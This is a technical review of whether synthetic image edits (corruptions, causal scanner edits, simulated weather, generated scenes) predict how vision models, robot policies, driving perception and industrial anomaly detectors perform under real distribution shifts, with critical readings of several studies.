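An average over corruptions might predict natural shifts better if it gave equal weight to different kinds of damage. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this idea with 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. For each pair of corruptions, they trained a classifier on each one and checked how much more robust it became to the other. They used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups. Five were roughly position shifts, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth was mixed.

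They then drew 1,000 random selections of each type and measured how closely 21 models' accuracy drops on each selection correlated with their drops on five natural sets. For selections of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when all six came from two groups and 0.72 when each came from a different group. Selections with three corruptions from each of the six groups averaged 0.75. Among selections of 12 that covered all the groups, the average fell from 0.74 for the balanced ones to 0.68 for the most uneven.

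The standard ImageNet-C set had an average correlation of 0.70, so the best selections improved on it only slightly overall. On ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the correlation rose much more, from 0.57 to 0.71. On ImageNetV2 it fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and the researchers could not explain why.

These correlations are much higher than the ones in the table above, probably in part because Laugros and colleagues did not subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy. Their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, for which Taori and colleagues measured accuracies of about 70% and 84%, although Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable accuracies. ImageNet-C's correlation of 0.86 with ImageNetV2 may largely reflect these differences in ordinary accuracy. The advice to cover several kinds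 of damage evenly is still sensible for a team that doesn't know what will change in use.

A team that knows which corruption matters for its system should check that corruption separately. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a strong correlation between average segmentation performance on synthetic corruptions and on real bad weather, but only weak correlations for fog and brightness individually.

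### Changing the scanner in an X-ray

Hospitals often know which scanner they are about to install, so they know which change to expect. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) edited images to simulate specific scanner changes and compared the results with real images from the new scanners. They tested pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, and classifiers that sort breast density into four categories on mammograms from the EMBED collection.

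Their generator is a deep structural causal model, which combines an image generator with a diagram of what affects what. In the diagram for the X-rays, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex both affect how the image looks, and neither affects the other. To edit an X-ray, the software first compresses it into a list of numbers z, which should describe whatever the scanner and sex do not determine, such as the shape of the ribs. It then changes the scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same numbers:

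z = encode(x, old scanner)

edited image = decode(z, new scanner)

Keeping z fixed is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy, so the edited image should look like the same chest scanned on the other machine. The generator learned the difference between scanners from real images of both, and training it did not require pneumonia labels.

The researchers trained classifiers of three designs, each with three random seeds. For the X-rays, they trained the classifiers on images from one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier finds sick patients without raising false alarms. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of patients who are sick. In the evaluation data, 6.1% of the Philips images showed pneumonia, but only 2.0% of the IDC images did. Without matching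 the real images, a classifier trained on Philips images could score lower on IDC images simply because fewer of those patients were sick.

The team therefore discarded images from the new scanner until the remaining set had the same mix of pneumonia and four age groups as the original test set. This reduced the IDC images from 10,837 to 2,542, of which 153 showed pneumonia. The edited set had the same size and share of pneumonia. For the mammograms, the team matched the mix of breast densities instead.

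As baselines, the researchers applied five simple changes to the original images, each at one fixed strength: gamma correction (which brightens or darkens the mid-tones), higher contrast, higher brightness, sharpening and blur. They also edited the recorded sex of the X-ray patients, alone and together with the scanner. The table compares the causal edits with the strongest simple changes.

| Change | Correlation with real drops: causal edit | Correlation: best simple change | Kendall's tau: causal edit | Kendall's tau: best simple change | Direction correct: causal edit |
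|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | up to 0.36 | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 0.53 | weaker | 96% |

One scanner change improved performance. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on the matched IDC images, and the causal edits predicted this improvement while the simple changes did not. In the other direction, performance fell substantially, and the causal edits had an average error of 0.017 in average precision, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple changes. For the improvement on IDC images, blur had a slightly smaller average error than the causal edits (0.031 compared with 0.032), even though it did not predict an improvement. An average error can be small just because a test predicts almost no change.

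The mammogram classifiers had been trained on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and the team tested them on three others. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the categories. The causal edits predicted the drop accurately for the Clearview CSm, with an average error of 0.003. For the Senograph 2000D their error was 0.031, barely better than the best simple change, at 0.033. The simple changes caused hardly any loss, so their error is roughly the size of the real drop. The causal edits therefore apparently reproduced only a small part of that drop. For the third scanner, the Lorad Selenia, all the errors were below 0.01 and the causal edits did slightly worse than every simple change.

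### What the correlation of 0.93 measures

The correlation for X-ray scanners combines 18 results, from nine classifiers trained on Philips images and nine trained on IDC images. Stammel and colleagues note that the results are not independent, because the classifiers share designs, training methods and test images, and therefore report no significance tests. The correlation provides less evidence than it would with 18 independent results.

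Pooling also mixes two kinds of prediction. A test can predict that moving to Philips images is harmful and moving to IDC images is not, or it can predict which classifier will lose most on a given scanner. Judging by the figures, the causal edits appear to have done well at the first task and poorly at the second. Of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 results, 81 contain one result from each direction. If performance rose for all nine classifiers in one direction and fell for all nine in the other, a test that detected only this difference would get all 81 pairs right. On the other 72 pairs, which compare classifiers on the same scanner, it would do no better than chance. Its tau would be 81 / 153 = 0.53, slightly higher than the reported 0.49.

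The edits may therefore be useful for deciding whether a new scanner needs attention but give little help in choosing between classifiers for it. The result for recorded sex is more encouraging, because its tau of 0.70 is higher than the difference between the two directions could produce alone. The edits must therefore have ranked some classifiers correctly within a direction. Reporting the ranking for each scanner separately would test this more directly, though with nine classifiers the figures would be uncertain.

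The generator was trained on real images from the target scanners. The researchers withheld the evaluation patients and the disease labels, so this was not cheating, but it limits how a hospital can use the method. The hospital could use unlabelled images from a new scanner and avoid paying radiologists to label them, but it could not test a scanner from which nobody has any images. The study gives no evidence about how many images the generator needs.

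The causal diagram may be wrong too. Pneumonia was about three times as common in the Philips images, so a generator trained without the diagnosis could learn faint signs of pneumonia as part of the Philips look. Adding those signs to an IDC image would change the correct answer. Stammel and colleagues raise a similar concern about recorded sex, since edits to it may include differences in how the images were taken. They recommend that radiologists examine the edited images in future work.

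The simple changes were also fairly weak baselines, as the researchers acknowledge. For the mammograms, a fixed increase in contrast gives the same result for every new scanner, so it cannot predict which scanner will cause more harm. A stronger baseline would adjust the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image to match the target scanner. If that predicted the real drops nearly as well as a causal generator, the hospital would not need the generator. A control edit that rebuilt each image with its original scanner label would also help.

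### Predicting a robot's failures

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited camera images to predict a robot arm's failures, although a single image cannot show whether the arm will grasp an object. They then tested the predictions on a real arm. They studied two policies, networks that turn camera images into movements. Both policies picked up objects about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions.

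The researchers used the image generator Imagen 3 to edit pictures from the robot's cameras. The 12 changes were red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue table, one of four distracting objects, a person standing nearby, and a different table height. Imagen 3 made four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected them all. This left 100 edited images for each change.

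The team did not run the policy's movements on these images. Instead, they measured how unfamiliar each image was to the policy, using the distance between its internal representation and those of the most similar training images. They set a threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images counted as unfamiliar, which matches the policies' ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate after an edit is then

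predicted success = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

If 90% of the images with a different table height exceed the threshold, the method predicts a success rate of 10%. This assumes that the robot fails as often as it sees something unfamiliar, which is an approximation because the robot may succeed on an unfamiliar image or fail on a familiar one.

The real results came from more than 500 trials on the robot, with at least 20 for each policy and condition. Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and real success across the 12 conditions was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 0.10 and 0.19. Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that changing the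 table height would do far more harm.

The predictions for the second policy were clearly off. Their average error was 0.19, while chance variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09 over the 12 conditions. Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless describe 0.19 as roughly within the noise. The first policy's error of 0.10 could be mostly noise. The distance calculation used different settings for the two policies, and if the researchers chose these after seeing the trials, predictions for a third policy would probably be worse.

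To test whether the edits caused the errors, the researchers repeated the predictions with real camera images of the 12 conditions. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. This suggests that more of the error came from using unfamiliarity to predict failure than from the edits. But there were only about 20 real images per condition, against 100 edited ones, so the predictions from real images were noisier. The edits also had visible flaws. Coloured lighting did not change the shadows, and a new object could have different shapes in the overhead and wrist camera views. Image edits also cannot reveal failures with invisible causes, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

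A later study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), did simulate the robot's movements. The team edited the first camera image, then had a version of the video generator Veo predict what the cameras would see as the policy moved the arm. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real cloths, toys and household objects. It ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

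For the strongest policy, the simulation predicted that distracting toys would harm performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The real results closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. The ranking was not quite perfect, since a perfect one would have a violation of zero. One reversed pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart would produce 0.06. The correlation is also weak evidence because it is based on only four kinds of change. When the team compared five policies on unfamiliar objects, the policies were hard to rank because all of them had low success rates.

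The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the simulation made the tasks look too hard. Both video simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), by contrast, tended to make the tasks too easy, although further training of one improved its ranking of the policies. A team therefore cannot reuse a correction from another simulator, and needs some real trials to learn even whether its own makes tasks too hard or too easy.

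### Named shifts, real examples and matched data

The clearest difference between the more and less successful predictions is that the better ones used more specific edits. The average over ImageNet-C's corruptions was used to predict performance on unusual viewpoints, newly collected photographs and video frames, none of which the corruptions were designed to imitate. The X-ray edits imitated a change to a particular scanner, and the robot edits imitated a blue table or a person nearby. To predict performance in snow, a tester should add the kind of snow the system will encounter, and should not expect the result to hold for night or rain.

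Training a generator on real examples of the target condition seems to help it predict the size of the drop. The X-ray generator was trained on images from both scanners, and its average error was less than half that of any simple change when classifiers moved from IDC to Philips images. The wildlife-camera editor, which came close to the real loss at night, was also trained on real night images. But real examples are not enough, since the mammogram generator was trained on Senograph 2000D images and still missed most of that machine's effect. They also may not be necessary for ranking conditions, since the robot studies used general-purpose image editors, with no pictures of the robot under the new conditions, and still ranked most of the conditions well.

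Testers need matched comparison data to tell whether their edits are good. In the OOD-CV comparison, the real and generated weather images were poorly matched, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in accuracy was due to unrealistic edits. If pneumonia had been left three times as common in one set of X-rays, a perfect scanner edit could have appeared to fail. However, matching discarded about three-quarters of the IDC images, and it balances only recorded features.

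These explanations are plausible but not established, because they come from comparing studies that also differ in their models, tasks and measures. A direct test would train several versions of the X-ray generator, one with no images from the target scanner and others with 100, 1,000 or 10,000. It would then compare the drop each version predicts with the drop measured on the same set of matched real images. The results would show a hospital how many images to collect from a new scanner before relying on the edits.

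## Weather edits for driving compared with real weather

Testers of driving systems mostly simulate weather, but other edits can hurt a model's performance just as much. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 segmentation models on six kinds of edit. Four change a single object's colour, material, size or position, and two change the weather or artistic style of the whole image. The images come from Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that include cars, buses and people but aren't driving data.

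Their tool, Gen4Seg, builds on a benchmark that the same group published in 2024. Both tools try to keep every object's outline in place, so that the original segmentation labels still fit the edited image. The 2024 version changed only appearance, and confined the edit by multiplying the editor's attention maps by the object's mask. This limited the area of the edit but couldn't correct a map that pointed to the wrong part of the object. Gen4Seg calculates a, the average share of attention that connects pixels inside the mask to the edited words, and adjusts the partly generated image to reduce

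(1 − a)²

Gen4Seg concentrates the effect of an edited word on the object it describes, such as "wooden" on a bench. It also restores the original image outside the mask after each step, and uses ControlNet, a neural network, to keep the picture aligned with the labelled outlines. To shrink or move an object, Gen4Seg shifts its pixels and label together, then repaints the gap.

The table shows how much of their score (the mean overlap with the true regions) the models lost on average.

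| Edit | Pascal VOC photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Object material | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Weather | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Style | 8.5% | 18.9% |
| Smaller object | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Moved object | 4.5% | 8.4% |

The first four rows exclude the harm caused by the editor itself, which was about one point in a control edit. The last two rows have no such control and report results for the more harmful of two settings.

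Yin and colleagues' conclusion that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material holds for the Pascal photographs but not for COCO, where every model lost more to style. One likely reason is that COCO's 172 classes include surroundings such as sky and grass. Snow changes these, but giving one object a new material does not. Some of the large loss on Pascal may also not reflect real mistakes, since a horse edited to look like stone is arguably a statue.

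The filter may also hide some failures. It drops any pixel where a separate segmentation model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the usual error for that class. If snow makes most models misjudge the edge of a car, the filter could remove that edge from the test.

For street scenes, Yin and colleagues measured the quality of the edited images but not the harm to a model, so their results don't show whether a model reacts to edited fog as it would to real fog. They added weather to Cityscapes photographs and compared the edited images with ACDC, the collection of real bad-weather driving scenes that Mahin and colleagues also used. Gen4Seg's fog had a Fréchet inception distance of 137, compared with 164 for Foggy Cityscapes (lower is better). For night scenes, Gen4Seg did worse than an older style-transfer method, scoring 187 against 154. According to the paper, the reference images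 were ACDC's photographs in normal conditions, so an edit that added too little fog could score well.

### Real and simulated weather in S2R-Bench

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models on real and simulated weather in *S2R-Bench*. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars. Their dataset contains 10,117 labelled frames, about half real and half simulated, in 151 sequences of roughly 20 seconds. The real frames include 2,206 in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow, 1,604 in fog and 600 with glare or overexposure.

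The researchers then applied four published simulation tools to a few of their clear-weather sequences. The fog in the camera images came from imgaug, one of the rule-based libraries discussed earlier. The researchers trained a camera detector and a lidar detector on clear data only, and scored from 0 to 100 how well each located cars in three dimensions.

| Detector and test data | Light snow | Moderate snow | Fog | Glare |
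|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, real | 25.2 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| Camera, 3D_Corruptions_AD | 21.8 | 15.4 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Camera, MultiCorrupt | 31.4 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Camera, RoboDepth | 23.1 | 16.4 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| Camera, Robo3D | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Lidar, real | 54.1 | 58.2 | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Lidar, 3D_Corruptions_AD | 25.6 | 22.7 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Lidar, MultiCorrupt | 33.2 | 33.2 | 24.4 | 33.2 |
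| Lidar, Robo3D | 15.1 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 33.2 |

As estimates of performance in real weather, the simulated scores erred in both directions, so no single correction could fix both errors. Simulated fog was much too easy for the camera detector, which scored 22.7 to 38.8 on it and 7.9 on real fog. Simulated light snow was much too hard for the lidar detector, which scored 15.1 to 33.2 on it and 54.1 on real snow.

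The camera detector's Robo3D scores, however, almost certainly come from unaltered images, so they don't measure the effect of simulated weather. The detector scored 38.78 under Robo3D in every condition. It also scored 38.78 with all four tools in a separate test of misaligned sensors, which shifts the lidar points but leaves the images unchanged. Without Robo3D, the scores on simulated fog range from 22.7 to 30.6, still about three to four times the score on real fog.

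The lidar results contain a similar repetition. The score 33.20 appears five times, under two tools and four conditions, which suggests it is the score on unaltered scans. If so, the detector did far better in real snow than on the clear-weather scans used to make the simulations. Snow is very unlikely to improve lidar detection by more than 20 points, so the snowy drives probably contained easier cars, such as closer or less hidden ones. Two of the tools lowered the score from 33.2 to between 15.1 and 25.6 in light snow, and the data are not enough to judge whether that drop is too large, too small or about right.

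The camera comparison has the same weakness. Real fog may be three times as harmful as the simulations suggest, or the foggy drives may have contained more distant cars. Telling these explanations apart would require a clear-weather score for the streets where the team recorded the fog.

Wang and colleagues report that a lidar detector trained on simulated data scored 24.42 on both simulated and real fog. This exact match is more likely to be a copying error than the result of a perfect simulation. The detector trained on clear data also scored 24.42 on simulated fog, and ten consecutive lidar scores appear in both sets of results, attributed to different tools.

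### What a matched test would need

A matched test measures the drops from real and edited weather against the same clear photographs. Suppose a detector scores 40 on clear photographs of a street and 25 on the same street in real fog, a drop of 15 points. The tester edits the clear photographs to the same visibility and the detector scores 31, so the edit reproduces 9 of the 15 points. If the tester had instead edited photographs of an easier street, where the detector scored 50 in clear air and 41 after the edit, the raw scores for real and edited fog would differ by 16 points. Ten of those points would come from the choice of street.

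The simplest setup is a fixed camera with parked cars and dummies at measured distances. The team photographs the scene in fog and again on a clear day with similar light, measuring visibility with an instrument each time. It then adds synthetic fog to the clear photographs to match the visibility measured in the real fog, and also makes control edits of the clear photographs. The detector should not have been trained on any of these scenes. Several foggy days are better than one long recording, because frames from a single bank of fog are not independent.

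ACDC matches its bad-weather photographs with clear ones of the same places, so a team could add synthetic weather to the clear photographs and compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop on the real bad-weather ones. The pairs would only be approximate because traffic moves, leaving different cars and pedestrians in each photograph, but this should matter less than the difference between two unrelated drives.

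### What an edited photograph leaves out

An edit usually changes the scene in front of the camera, but real weather also affects the camera. In snow, Wang and colleagues recorded images blurred by mist or dust, which they attribute to large temperature differences between indoors and outdoors. They also describe ice, water and snow blocking the sensors. Software can draw drops on a lens, but how long real drops stay depends on the vehicle. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements that keeps its robotaxis' sensors clear. Testing such a car with permanent drops would exaggerate the harm, but leaving the drops out would hide what happens when the cleaning fails.

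Cameras also adjust to the light. On a dark, snowy afternoon, a camera may lengthen its exposure from 2 to 20 milliseconds. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second then moves 10 centimetres during the exposure instead of 1, and the cyclist blurs. Snow on the ground can have the opposite effect. It brightens the scene, so the camera shortens its exposure, and a person in dark clothes can become an almost black shape. Adding snow to a noon photograph keeps the sharpness and noise of the noon exposure.

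An edit that adds snow to the camera image, like one that adds vehicle spray, leaves the lidar and radar data unchanged. Real snowflakes reflect lidar pulses and add false points to the scan, while radar is less affected, according to Wang and colleagues. A car that combines these sensors may therefore pass a test with edited images but fail in real snow.

People also behave differently in bad weather. When snow is added to a summer recording, drivers still travel at summer speeds and pedestrians still use pavements that real snow might have blocked. Waymo reports that its system draws conclusions from what other road users do and adapts to blocked roads and detours. For such a system, the road users' behaviour in the edited recording would conflict with the snow in the images. This matters less for a detector that processes single images than for software that predicts whether someone will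 cross the road.

Finally, weather changes over time, and so do the errors it causes. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in 20% of snowy frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in any given ten frames in a row is about one in ten million, and tracking software can bridge the shorter gaps. If the misses happen because ice covers part of the lens, the pedestrian may disappear for several seconds. A test on separate images would measure the same 20% miss rate in both cases.

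### Artificial rain has to be measured

A test track with overhead sprinklers avoids some of these problems, because real water reaches the lens, the lidar and the radar. But track operators usually describe the rain by the sprinkler setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, the June 2026 study of artificial rain, cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two European sites. At CARISSMA, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At PAVIN, a setting of 50 produced about 39. A car that passed a test "at 50 mm per hour" at CARISSMA would have faced only about 62% of that rainfall, and less than a car tested at the same setting at PAVIN.

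Wrong settings can lead to a wrong conclusion as well as a wrong label. In one experiment that the study cites, a lidar received fewer points from a target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed this to a different nozzle arrangement, which had changed the size and spread of the drops. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that the lidar works better in a cloudburst than in ordinary heavy rain.

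The June study also measured the rain in its own facility, at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. With the machine set to "drizzle", average rainfall along six lengthwise paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. Anything above 7.6 mm per hour is heavy rain by the British levels used earlier. The artificial rain also contained many small, slow drops, unlike natural rain, in which larger drops fall faster.

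To describe what a sensor meets along a path, the study proposes three numbers. The calculation starts with an instrument that sorts the drops at each point by size and speed into a table of 32 × 32 cells. Software compares this table with the average table for natural rain of nearly the same intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou over a year. The result is a realism score w, which would be 1 for a perfect match. If R is the rainfall at each point, then

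equivalent rainfall = Σ(w × R) / Σw

The equivalent rainfall is an average weighted by realism score, so points with natural-looking drops count for more. For two points with rainfall of 10 and 16 mm per hour and realism scores of 0.6 and 0.2, it is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 16) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 11.5 mm per hour, while the plain average is 13.

The second number is a margin of uncertainty, based on how much the rainfall varies along the path. The software widens this margin if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away falls outside the range recorded in real rain of the same intensity. The third number is the average realism along the path.

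| Path | Equivalent rainfall (mm per hour) | Average realism |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The researchers recommend paths IV and VI. Path V had the most natural drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than in real rain, which widened the margin.

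The measurements are strong evidence against trusting the setting on the machine. The evidence for the new score is weaker because paths IV and VI already stood out on simple measures of how evenly the rain fell, so the experiment doesn't show that the longer calculation leads to better choices. The experiment also covers only one setting at one facility, and the natural samples stop at 20 mm per hour, so the method could not yet be used to assess the 31 mm per hour at CARISSMA.

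The lidar readings in real rain come from RainSense, a set of 728 recordings with measured rainfall and dummies at 20 and 40 metres. These recordings are nearly enough for a matched test of edited images. A team could photograph the same dummies in dry weather with the same camera, add synthetic rain at the recorded intensity, and compare a detector's drop in performance on the edited images with its drop in real rain.

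### Graded fog for cameras, lidar and radar

Real fog is harder to grade than sprinkler rain. ACDC has about 1,000 fog photographs, but nobody measured the fog's density. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) is fully simulated, with 666 scenes recorded in the driving simulator CARLA, half by day and half at night, for a total of 132,996 frames. Each scene is available in clear air and in fog at three levels of visibility, about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The traffic, sensor positions and labels are identical in all four versions.

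For the camera images, they used the standard fog equation with exact distances from the simulator. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the strength of its echo from an object R metres away is proportional to

exp(−2αR)

where α is the density of the fog per metre. In the densest fog, α is 0.06. A car 25 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast in the camera image, but its lidar echo has only 5% of its strength in clear air. If the fog itself reflects more light than the car, the software replaces the car's point with a false one closer to the sensor. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets measure at most 0.04 millimetres, too small to weaken the signal noticeably.

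A camera detector was trained on clear scenes and tested on 7,188 frames at each fog level. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of vehicles that the detector found.

| Visibility | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.818 | 0.558 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.775 | 0.440 |
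| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.689 | 0.253 |

Fog mainly made the detector miss vehicles. In the lightest fog, its detections were slightly more reliable than in clear air, so a tester who counted only false alarms would have found no problem. In the densest fog, it missed three-quarters of the vehicles.

Some of those vehicles were impossible to see, because the labels extend to 100 metres, twice the visibility. But a detector trained on the same fog scored 0.647, so most of the loss probably came from unfamiliar images rather than invisible vehicles.

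The dataset can also be used to test whether a detector performs better on images that are more similar to clear photographs. Panwar and colleagues ran the foggy images through haze-removal software, then through the detector trained on clear scenes. A method from 2009 raised the detector's score in the densest fog from 0.272 to 0.438, even though its output was less similar to the clear original than the foggy image was, by a standard measure of structural similarity. A neural network trained on FogDrive produced images much closer to the originals, but the detector did no better on them than on the older method's output. Similarity measures like these would therefore be a poor way to judge whether edited fog is good enough for a stress test.

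Combining sensors gave a less certain result. Adding radar to a detector that uses camera and lidar raised its score by about 0.01 at every fog level, from 0.655 to 0.663 in the densest fog. The gain was smallest in the densest fog, though it should have grown as the fog thickened if radar were making up for what fog hides. The version with radar was also trained for extra rounds, which could explain a gain of this size. The simulated radar faces forward and covers less than half of the labelled vehicles, so a real car with radar on all sides might benefit more.

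FogDrive is well suited to measuring how a detector's performance changes with visibility while everything else stays fixed. It can't show whether performance changes the same way in real fog, and Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result against real measurements. FogDrive has no labelled pedestrians or cyclists. Its night scenes need particular caution, because the standard fog equation suits only daylight.

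### Generated scenes at Waymo and Waabi

Companies have begun to generate whole drives instead of editing recorded images. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction. Examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees. Engineers can also rearrange the road and the traffic, or send the car along a different route from the one it drove. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

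The model addresses two of the gaps in edited photographs by generating lidar data along with the camera images and making the scene respond to what the car does. But a responsive scene is harder to check. If the simulated car brakes, the generator has to show the right consequences, so judging individual frames isn't enough. Waymo also values the model for situations its cars have never encountered, and it has no recordings of its own from those situations to compare with the generated lidar.

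There is little public evidence of how accurate the simulator is. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement came without benchmark results or independent evaluations. Later that month, Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported Waymo's statement that internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but the company did not share the measurements. Waymo also said that over 127 million miles, its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers. That record is evidence about the cars on roads they have driven and doesn't show how well the simulator reproduces snow.

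Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, gave Axios a "realism score" of 99.7%. Waabi recreates real drives in its simulator, matching the road users and their behaviour, the weather, the light and the state of the road. It then compares the path its system takes in the simulation with the path it takes in the real drive. Comparing matched scenes is the right kind of design, but a single percentage can be high even when results in rare weather are poor. Suppose the score is an average over 1,000 drives, of which 10 are in snow and the rest are in clear weather. If agreement is 99.9% on the clear drives and 80% on the snowy ones, the average is 99.7%.

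The path is also a coarse measure of perception. A car may drive past a pedestrian on the pavement in both versions, even though it detected the pedestrian in only one. Safaei and colleagues call their comparison of the evidence behind a model's outputs a diagnostic, not a safety certificate, and the same limit applies to comparing paths.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Real drives in the same weather would answer much of this objection. By October 2025, Waymo's cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and the company says it validates winter driving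 on public roads and closed courses as well as in simulation. Waymo could take clear-weather recordings of streets its cars have also driven in snow, generate snowy versions of them, and publish how much detection worsens in the generated snow and in the real snow.

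## Lighting, background and material edits in industrial inspection

Factories can rarely train an inspection system on thousands of labelled defects, because a good production line makes few defective parts and nobody can list every possible defect. Most inspection systems are therefore anomaly detectors, trained only on good parts. They give each new part an anomaly score that measures how much it differs from the good ones, and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold.

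A scratch raises an anomaly detector's score, but so can a new lamp, a camera that has slipped by a few degrees, or a batch of castings with a shinier surface. Such harmless changes often make the detector reject good parts, whereas added snow mostly makes a driving system miss pedestrians. False alarms are easier to measure because the test needs only good parts, which a factory has in abundance, and the correct answer for each remains "good" after an edit to the lighting or background.

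### How PatchCore scores a part

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used anomaly detector. PatchCore passes each photograph of a defect-free part through a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. From the network's middle layers, it takes a list of numbers, or feature vector, for each small patch of the image and averages it with those of neighbouring patches so that it also describes the surroundings. PatchCore stores all these vectors in a memory bank.

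*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that a typical image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 photographs produce about 200,000 vectors. Searching all of them for every new part would be slow, so PatchCore keeps only a fraction. It repeatedly adds the vector furthest from those it has already kept, which preserves rare but acceptable features, such as a weld mark that appears on one part in fifty.

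To score a new image, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch to the most similar vector in the bank, then takes the largest of these distances:

score = maxₚ minₘ ‖zₚ − m‖

Here zₚ is the feature vector of patch p, and m runs over the memory bank. The full method also raises the score if the closest vector in the bank is unusual. The patch distances form a map that shows where the suspected defect is.

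Suppose the patches on good parts usually lie within 2 units of the bank, and the threshold is 3. The detector rejects a part with a scratched patch at 4.5 units. But a reflection from a new lamp could put one patch of a good part at 3.3, and the detector would then reject that part too, even if its other 783 patches look normal. If the patches were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per part would mean that about one patch in 78,000 exceeds the threshold. A rate of one patch in 9,400 would raise that to 8% of parts. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the real figures differ, but a lamp can cause many rejections while affecting very little of each image.

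### The cost of more false alarms

On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 0.1% of them defective, a detector that rejects 1% of good parts would wrongly reject about 100 a day. If replacing a lamp raised that rate to 8%, it would wrongly reject about 800. Even if the detector caught all 10 defective parts in both cases, the share of rejected parts that are defective would fall from one in 11 to one in 81. At a minute per part, checking the rejects by hand would take more than 13 hours a day instead of less than two.

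A tester can notice a change of this size with 200 good parts. The expected number of false alarms among them is 16 under the new lamp and 2 under the old one. Photographing the same parts under the old lamp and editing the images to imitate the new one would show whether the edit predicts the increase.

### Why AUROC can miss the problem

Most papers on anomaly detection report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold.

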